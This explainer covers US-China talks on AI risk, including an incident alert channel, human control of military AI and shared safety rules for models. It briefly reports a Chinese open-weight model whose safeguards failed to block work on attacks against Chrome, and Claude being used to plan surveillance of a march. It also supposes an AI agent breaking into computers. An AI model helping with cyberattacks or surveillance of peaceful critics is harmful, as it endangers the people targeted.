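The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in California in 2023. Their officials met again in Geneva in May 2024, with poor results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". But in November 2024, the two presidents agreed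 in Peru that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, calls this agreement largely symbolic but sees it as proof that rivals can agree on which risks are unacceptable.

Interest revived in 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which alarmed the American and Chinese governments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They published separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are nearly the same, except that the American one uses "super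 intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese one uses AI.

Accounts differ more about the next meeting, between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, and did not mention the military. Nobody has said what counts as a "major" action. If the two sides don't share an account of what they agreed, neither can credibly accuse the other of breaking it.

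The dialogue also has more practical aims. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The chip dispute had derailed talks in 2024, but this time the leaders still met and expected to meet again in December.

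The incident channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. Governments will find accidents much easier to report, since a government that launched an attack has no reason to announce it.

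#### A shared interest in stopping others

The two powers have the most common ground on criminals and terrorists. Zheng compares this with nuclear terrorism, which the major powers agreed to treat as unacceptable even while they threatened each other with nuclear weapons. As a result, the UN Security Council required every country in 2004 to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. An equivalent for AI could require each government to regulate its own developers without asking any government to limit its own use of AI.

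Kyle Chan suggests that the United States and China begin with common safety rules for models, covering help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. Without them, a terrorist can choose the less careful country's models. Tests show that this problem is real, since the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not block work on attacks against Chrome. Chan also wants an emergency line for cases in which a group makes its attack look like the other country's. This could prevent a war and would require very little from either side.

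His proposal that they share information about malicious users is riskier. American companies could warn Chinese ones about someone trying to make a virus, and vice versa. But a Chinese state security bureau used Claude to plan surveillance of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, so Beijing might well label peaceful critics living abroad as dangerous users. The exchange would be safer if it covered attack methods and included names only when both countries would treat the suspected act as a serious crime.

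Qi recommends starting with small, separate steps of this kind, so that officials can build trust before attempting anything ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.
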